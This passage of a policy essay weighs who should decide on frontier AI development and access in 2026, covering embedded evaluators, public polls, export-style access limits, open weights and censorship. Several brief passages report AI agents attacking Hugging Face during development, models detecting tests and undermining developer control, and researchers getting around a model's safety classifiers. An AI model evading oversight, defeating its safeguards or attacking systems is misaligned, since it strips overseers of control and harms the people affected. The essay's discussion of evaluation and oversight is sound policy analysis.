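A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be worth having. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also hurt Anthropic most while it had the best models. The risk of capture is greater in definitions and exemptions, which companies are well placed to draft and few legislators can check.

### Elected governments

An elected government has the best claim to bind people who disagree with it. Voters can remove it, courts can overrule it, and it represents citizens who have never used an AI product. Its weakness is a lack of expertise. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare, explains that rigid hiring rules and low salaries make it hard for governments to hire and keep people who can interpret the companies' data. The technology also changes faster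 than the law, so rules designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial changes for GPT-4. Because the worst harms might be irreversible, regulators would have to act before they occurred.

Governments have conflicts of interest as well. The Trump administration wants to win a race with China, and its armed forces buy AI. The Free Beacon describes a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) over who decides how the military may use the technology. A government with military uses in mind may restrict everyone's access except its own. The executive can also act without a legislative vote, as it did in June when it barred foreign nationals from using two models.

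Elections give voters only loose control over the officials who would make the daily decisions. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, notes that Congress has never specified how safe bank supervisors should make banks. Removing all risk would leave households and businesses with far less credit, so supervisors use their own judgement about which practices to stop. When a bank fails, almost anyone can blame them, because there is no agreed standard to judge them by. An AI agency with a duty to prevent "unacceptable" risk would be in the same position, with its staff deciding how much danger to accept to avoid delay because the legislature had avoided that decision.

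*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* therefore treats this kind of discretion as a last resort. Governments should give it to officials only if no other form of regulation would work, supervision could achieve the aim, and the aim matters more than the danger of giving them so much power.

The Lawfare article proposes a compromise modeled on the regulation of brokers in the United States, who belong to an industry body called FINRA. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, FINRA and its predecessors have relied on the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel offenders. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews the rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions. A similar body for AI could use industry money to pay market salaries and update its standards without waiting for Congress.

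An AI body would also be an obvious target for capture. The Lawfare article correctly replies that every system faces this danger, including the present one, in which technology companies influence policy through opaque lobbying. But the danger is greater for a body that depends on a few firms. An AI body might depend on five, while FINRA oversees more than 3,000, few of which could damage it by withholding support.

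### Experts inside the companies

Outside experts could provide the knowledge that governments lack without sharing the companies' stake in the result. Leicht argues in *Send Them In* that giving such experts power over frontier developers is the best way for the US government to keep up. Until 2026, most outside experts saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model may do its worst damage while the company is using it internally, the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may detect that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught them.

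Evaluators embedded in a company can examine its models and procedures much earlier. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they examine.

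The six people on the METR team have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in them. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

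METR used that right three weeks later. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

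Readers can therefore learn that an expert disagrees with the company, but often cannot check who is right. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help everyone else do the same. But redaction sometimes hides less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

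OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors and set out a task for each. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Goodfire studies models' internal workings during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the non-profit Transluce is reviewing the company's alignment tests. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

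The terms differ considerably, as three of the arrangements show:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Embedded staff for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
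| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in set categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether it considers redactions justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

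Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its evaluators' access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. The most serious limit is a ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because the public knows least about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but answers to the foundation, not the public.

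Apollo Research's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

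Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. She said employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. The Race to the Top has had a modest result so far, since OpenAI has matched what Anthropic announced more closely than what Anthropic does.

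Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf objects that the law requires bank supervisors to be there, and that a bank can be fined severely for obstructing them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI industry paid them what it pays its own staff, it would be funding its own oversight, but without matching salaries, they could multiply their pay by taking a job at the company they were examining. Karpf thinks the evaluators would more likely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

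Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies this criticism to METR. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He admits he cannot prove that they intended the money for METR. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

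These ties are good reasons to want more than one evaluator, but METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that it does not simply protect the company. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight". Even independent-minded evaluators can depend on a company in practice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked unpaid, did not see all the relevant files and used $400,000 of credits from OpenAI to run OpenAI's models.

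A law could remove some of these weaknesses by giving evaluators a right of entry, public funding and a duty to report to a government agency. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes that supervisors see any evidence a company's own safety team relies on, with the most access to the evidence that matters most to the company's case that a model is safe. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

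Even a well-funded evaluator with full access should not make the final decision alone. Experts can help estimate whether a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point or three. But their expertise doesn't settle how to weigh that reduction against the deaths of people waiting for a cure, or how much future generations count, and they have no more authority over those questions than anyone else.

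### What polls can and cannot settle

The obvious alternative is to ask the public. Polls have found that most Americans are wary of rapid AI development, although the size of the majority depends on the question asked and sometimes on who funded the poll.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, shortly before it published the Statement on Superintelligence. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the institute, Hardin (2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This figure includes people who thought nobody should ever develop it. The survey also found that 73% supported robust regulation and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Making development conditional on safety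 attracts agreement, since few people would choose to build something before it was safe.

Tegmark summed up the poll by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone who did not choose unregulated development, which could include people with no opinion and people who want superintelligence soon but under some rules.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reported the finding in the title of their October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Neither organisation is campaigning for a ban, and NORC recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which avoids the bias of surveys that anyone can volunteer for. But someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a worldwide ban or only fewer chatbots at work, so the finding doesn't show which policy people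 support.

Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 US adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules. The survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, exists to strengthen America's position in technological competition, so it had little reason to seek that answer. The result is strong evidence that many people would accept some delay, but it does not show how long a delay they would accept. The question also combined catastrophic risk with the more familiar worry about personal data.

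Two sets of polls from 2023 show that framing alone can change support for a pause. After the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, surveys by the polling company YouGov found 58% to 61% support, depending on the wording. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a survey of 2,444 US adults for the research group Rethink Priorities, used a more neutral question and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Supporters outnumbered opponents in both sets of polls, but a difference of seven to ten points would decide many referendums.

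These majorities don't settle who should have the power to slow AI down. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Many people evidently want someone to control AI but don't trust the government or companies, the two most likely candidates, to do it.

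Even when a majority wants to slow AI development, there may be no majority for any particular plan. Suppose that 60 people in 100 want slower development, but 25 of them want a treaty, 20 a national agency and 15 voluntary action by companies. The other 40 want no slowdown. "No slowdown" then has more support than any of the three plans, even though most people want a slowdown.

A citizens' assembly is one way to get past such disagreements. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, and the members hear evidence and discuss it for days or weeks before making recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly recommended a change, parliament called the vote, and about two-thirds of voters approved. The assembly's 99 members had more time than most voters to learn about the issue, but the whole electorate had the authority to decide.

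Several smaller exercises have asked members of the public about AI. In 2023, 11 members of the British public followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit and wrote recommendations. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 citizens to discuss the European Union's approach to AI. Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave, and Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for a model. Participants were able to discuss technical questions, but the organisers did not ask them to decide whether frontier development should pause. Meta and Anthropic also chose the topics of their exercises and were free to ignore the results.

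The redactions described above would soon hamper an assembly on a pause. Its members could hardly judge how close the companies are to full recursive self-improvement if even METR cannot publish its best evidence. They could hear some of it in private, as a jury sometimes does, but other voters would then have to trust them. Voters also increasingly get information from the AI products under debate. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

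### Countries that build no frontier models

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, where almost all frontier developers are based. They did not elect either government, but a catastrophe would affect them too. Some political philosophers hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Applied strictly to frontier AI, this principle would give every country a say in every large training run.

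Countries can have a say without each having a veto, however. If every country had a veto, a single government could block development, and another could block any attempt to restrict it. People normally need others' consent to expose them to a serious risk, but not to stop making a product. Countries without frontier models therefore have a stronger claim to object to dangerous training than to demand that it continue. Their claim to keep a service is stronger once their hospitals and businesses depend on it. Foreign users of two American models briefly faced losing access in June.

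Other countries' influence currently depends more on the industries they host than on how much AI could harm their people. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan manufactures most leading AI chips. Either could do more to slow frontier training than Brazil or Nigeria, which have far larger populations. In 2025, the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. These give other countries information and a chance to be heard, but no power over any company.

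These countries would not necessarily vote for a pause. A poor country with few doctors may gain more from cheap medical advice from AI than a rich one, but it may also be less able to defend its banks and power stations against AI agents. Campaigners for a pause and companies opposed to one both claim to speak for humanity, but most of the evidence about what people want comes from surveys of Americans.

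## Whether access should be limited to chosen users

In 2026 governments did little to control who may develop frontier AI, but they and AI companies made many decisions about who may use it. Limiting access allows the developer to train the model but keeps most people from using it, so someone has to choose the users and justify the choice to everyone else.

### Ways to limit access

The narrowest limit is internal use, where only the developer's own staff and software run the model. A limited release also gives chosen outsiders access, either permanently or as a stage before general release. A developer can instead release the model to everyone and block some requests, usually with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Access rules can also exclude whole categories of people, whatever they want the model for. The US government excluded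 people by nationality in June 2026, and some rules for chatbots exclude people by age.

| Limit | Who can use the model | Danger it reduces | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | Misuse by customers | Escape, theft of the weights, misuse by staff |
| Limited release | Organisations that the developer or a government approves | Misuse by strangers | Leaks from a partner; weaker defences for everyone else |
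| General release with blocked requests | Anyone, for most purposes | Misuse of particular skills | Users who get past the safeguards |
| Exclusion by nationality | Citizens of the permitted countries | Use by foreign adversaries | Domestic criminals and false identities |

All these limits work only if the developer keeps the weights closed, since nobody needs permission to run an open model.

### A head start for defenders

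On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The general-purpose model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can use to break in. Software owners can use the same skill to find and patch the flaws first, so Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* names Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

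The plan had some independent support. Willison (2026) accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, so it would have been useful to attackers too.

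Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic expected more patches to follow, since the software industry usually allows 90 days for a fix, and it had probably missed some patches in its count. But serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

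Where maintainers are already overwhelmed, giving the model to more people would produce more reports than fixes and help more attackers, which supports a limited release. But companies that own their code can fix it themselves. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They could presumably have used a stronger model just as quickly, so excluding them probably left some vulnerabilities unpatched for longer.

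A limited release also lets the developer know who its users are and require them to meet security standards, whereas under a public release someone whose account it closes may open another. The developer can also withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected, as long as it has kept the weights private.

But a programme of this kind can't reach most defenders. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the programme's 200 or so partners make up one in a thousand. To reach the rest, Anthropic would need a version it could sell to people it had not vetted.

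### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to chosen Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that, according to Perez, diverted requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Fable was the first model of its class released to the general public. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had initially considered Mythos too dangerous for general release.

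On 2 June Anthropic was still saying that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards for such a release. It doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch. Its own teams, the US and British governments and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. This work must have been nearly finished on 2 June, but the sudden change of position made it easier to accuse the company of haste.

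On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

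The government has not published the directive, so its reasons are known mainly from officials' remarks. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports a similar accusation from David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI chief but still co-led a council of Trump's advisers. The German broadcaster DW reports that the administration also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse powerful models.

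Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a more detailed account. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers obtained only routine defensive work. The most serious item was a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and several of Anthropic's own weaker models, could produce it too. Anthropic argued that if the government treated every such finding as grounds for a recall, new frontier releases would essentially stop across the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

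Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not released evidence that would let outsiders check the company's account. If the account is right, the order removed a model but left the capability available. The government's best defence is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so public safety depends on the safeguards alone, and even a harmless failure is a reason to look for a worse one. That would justify urgent testing, but it is a weak reason for a rule based on nationality, because American criminals could exploit a weakness in the safeguards as easily as foreign ones.

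More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. In their letter, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders without a good reason was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing quickly. Many of them regularly used other models for the same work. That weakens the government's case, but it also suggests that they still had useful tools during the few weeks without Mythos.

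Trump soon sounded friendlier than his officials. In an interview published on 19 June, he said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" after the order and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). His statement is compatible with the senior official's, because he was praising the company's quick response to the order, while the official had criticised what it did beforehand.

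The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

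Nationality was an especially clumsy way to choose users. The order excluded foreign engineers who had helped build the models and foreign organisations that Anthropic had vetted, but it did not exclude Americans with criminal intentions. To obey such an order without withdrawing the model from everybody, a company would have to establish every user's citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for this. Identity checks would take away some users' privacy, and a foreign intelligence service could probably get past them with a borrowed or stolen American identity.

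### GPT-5.6 and the White House's choice of users

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile users got access (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, 2026).

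OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that access was to start with 20 partners, and that Altman told employees the government was approving it "customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) also reports that the administration had to approve each customer.

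In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to letting the government choose the model's users, though it complied with the process. It wrote that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber-defenders and others who needed them. In tests on two web browsers, Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, had found flaws but had not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way someone might use a model, and gave this as one reason it supported a phased release.

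The Commerce Department's testing centre examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July, after 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing of new models and did not authorise compulsory licensing.

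A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies and other organisations could have the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. The administration had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and fix software flaws. One source said Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. Another said future limited releases would need explicit government approval of the partners, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. The White House again replied that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

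The denial could be legally correct and still misleading about what happened. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, and Perez attributes its delay to voluntary agreements with the government. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models off the market. A company in that position has good reason to treat a request as an order, even without a threat. The reports of White House approval rely largely on anonymous sources, although Altman's memo supports them for GPT-5.6.

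The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Under the June order, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before any "trusted partner" receives it. A classified threshold determines which models are covered, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies were eager to become trusted partners, but that nobody outside the administration seemed to know how the scheme worked.

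Keeping the threshold secret can be sensible when publishing it would show attackers what a model can do. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules on who qualifies as a partner. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan (2026), wants a civilian agency to govern AI so that the public can see and question its decisions.

### What limited access costs

Defenders outside the programme are the first to lose when access is limited. A hospital or small software company may have the same vulnerabilities as a Glasswing partner but lack the means to find them. It gets some protection when a partner patches software they both use, which is a good reason to start with the makers of operating systems and browsers. But the partner can't access or fix code the hospital wrote for itself.

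The chosen organisations also gain an advantage over their competitors. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Two of the first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, and a smaller rival without Mythos would struggle to match them. Economists call income from this kind of privilege a rent. Companies will spend money lobbying for it, and those that have it may resist opening the programme to others.

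If the government chooses the users, it also gains political power. Officials could reward a friendly company with early access or punish a critic by withholding it. The sources do not show that the administration did this, but without published criteria, an excluded company could hardly prove it. The suspicion is reasonable because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models. Anthropic had gone to court to challenge the Defense Secretary's attempt to declare it a risk to military supply chains.

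Foreign customers also have to worry about losing access. The administration wants the world to use American AI, but Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the June order gave foreign governments and companies a reason not to rely on it. In July the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A European hospital that builds its systems on an American model now has to plan for losing it overnight. Even if Washington never issues another such order, some buyers will pay for a weaker model that they expect to keep.

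The benefits of a limit also shrink once other developers catch up. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. Later that month, Anthropic cited two benchmarks on which Mythos Preview was still the best at exploiting flaws, so the comparison depended on the test. On 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on one of those benchmarks. Anthropic had estimated in early June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

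Sacks concluded that limits were a mistake. Two weeks after he accused Anthropic of recklessness, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quoted his warning that the United States would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". He evidently wanted the company to be more careful and the government to leave it alone. But even a short head start can be useful. If a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, 80 days is enough to fix many of them, provided maintainers have the staff. A short head start is better evidence against a permanent list of approved users than against a temporary one.

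### Open weights

On 24 July, Microsoft and other companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Willison, 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. He reads it as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting open models after what happened to Fable 5.

The letter's signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because they too are subject to breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect. If only a few companies hold the most advanced models, a fault at one of them can affect everyone who depends on it. Open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The signatories also defend distillation as legitimate and widely used, and ask policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

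Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, it responded that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei repeated his warnings that authoritarian governments could build stronger models than America's and that people could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Both sides had commercial reasons for their views. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips that anyone can use to run open ones, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them.

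The June withdrawal is evidence for both sides. Anthropic could remove Fable 5 within hours because it had kept the weights. If it had published them, the Commerce Department's letter would not have affected copies people had already downloaded. But the withdrawal also showed the kind of single point of failure the letter describes, because it cut off a model that Anthropic said was available to hundreds of millions of people. It would not have affected a hospital running an open model on its own computers.

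Publishing the weights would also have removed the difference between Fable and Mythos. Fable's classifiers are separate systems that Anthropic runs alongside the model, so anyone with the weights could run the model without them. The model would still have its own training to refuse dangerous requests, but users of open models can train that away too. A developer probably cannot publish the weights of a model this capable and still keep some requests blocked.

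The harm from publishing an open model depends on what people can already download. A model far ahead of existing open ones could give every attacker a new capability at once, but one weaker than those gives attackers almost nothing. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the government in June said China's models were "only months behind the best American models". On 17 July the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

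The gap depends on the starting date. Kimi K3 arrived 38 days after the public release of Fable 5 but 101 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the gap is wider if the comparison includes models that American companies have not released. Similar overall performance does not prove equal ability to carry out cyberattacks. Still, an open model that matches a restricted one ends most of the defenders' head start, whether or not the restricted model ever goes on sale.

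The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary vetting, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The exemption makes sense for weak models, whose developers might not be able to afford a long review. But price is a poor measure of danger. A capable open model needs testing before publication more than a closed one does, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The administration also largely excluded open-source developers when it previewed the vetting framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that keeping the framework secret favours the large companies that have read its rules.

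An American ban on open weights would not stop Chinese developers from publishing theirs, and it could lead American researchers and small companies to rely on Chinese models. A delay is easier to defend than a ban. A developer could first sell a new model through its own servers, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights once defenders have had time to patch the flaws the model can find. That would give up some of the benefits of openness for a few months, and the developer could still decide not to publish.

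### Keeping the strongest models internal

By November, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a much stricter limit, reserving future models for internal use, according to Mills's report for Axios. The report described staff who no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

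Restricting a model to internal use prevents customers from misusing it, and the public can still benefit from some of its work. When Anthropic scanned open-source projects with Mythos Preview, the maintainers received the reports without having access to the model. A company could likewise share results from medical research or mathematics. But the company alone would choose which problems to work on. It could also use the model to compete with companies that could not buy anything comparable.

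Anthropic argues that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is a convenient position for a business that earns its money from releases. The attack on Hugging Face nevertheless supports this argument, because the attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A model used only inside a company can also speed up the development of its successors, and its weights are an attractive target for thieves. Fewer outsiders would be able to find faults in it, as Amazon's researchers did in Fable 5. If staff can't contain a model during a test, they have to restrict what it can reach or stop running it, because limiting who can use it will not solve the problem.

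## Whether restricting AI is censorship

Some critics call restrictions on AI censorship because people use AI models to read, learn and write, and withholding a model can cut them off from information and a means of expression. Most of the legal dispute has taken place in the United States, where the First Amendment to the Constitution bars the government from abridging "the freedom of speech".

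Censorship is the suppression of expression by someone with power over it, because of what it conveys or what people might do after hearing it. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech, partly because the public never learns what was suppressed. Viewpoint discrimination means treating speakers differently because of their opinions, for example by letting people praise a war but not condemn it.

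The right to receive information belongs to the audience, so a government can violate it by keeping a book from readers even if the author has no rights in that country. Officials can also suppress speech without an order, by hinting to a publisher or internet company that trouble will follow if it doesn't cooperate. Lawyers call this "jawboning".

The argument that withholding a model is censorship has four premises:

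1. A model's output is speech, or conveys it.
2. People have a right to use models to learn and write.
3. An order that withholds a model stops this speech in advance.
4. The government may stop speech in advance only with the strongest justification.

### Is a model's output speech?

A Florida court considered this question after a 14-year-old boy who had grown attached to a chatbot character killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

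In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once asserted its customers' rights in challenging a law against selling beer to young men. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbot to video games, which the Supreme Court protects because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, but in her view it had not explained how the two were similar.

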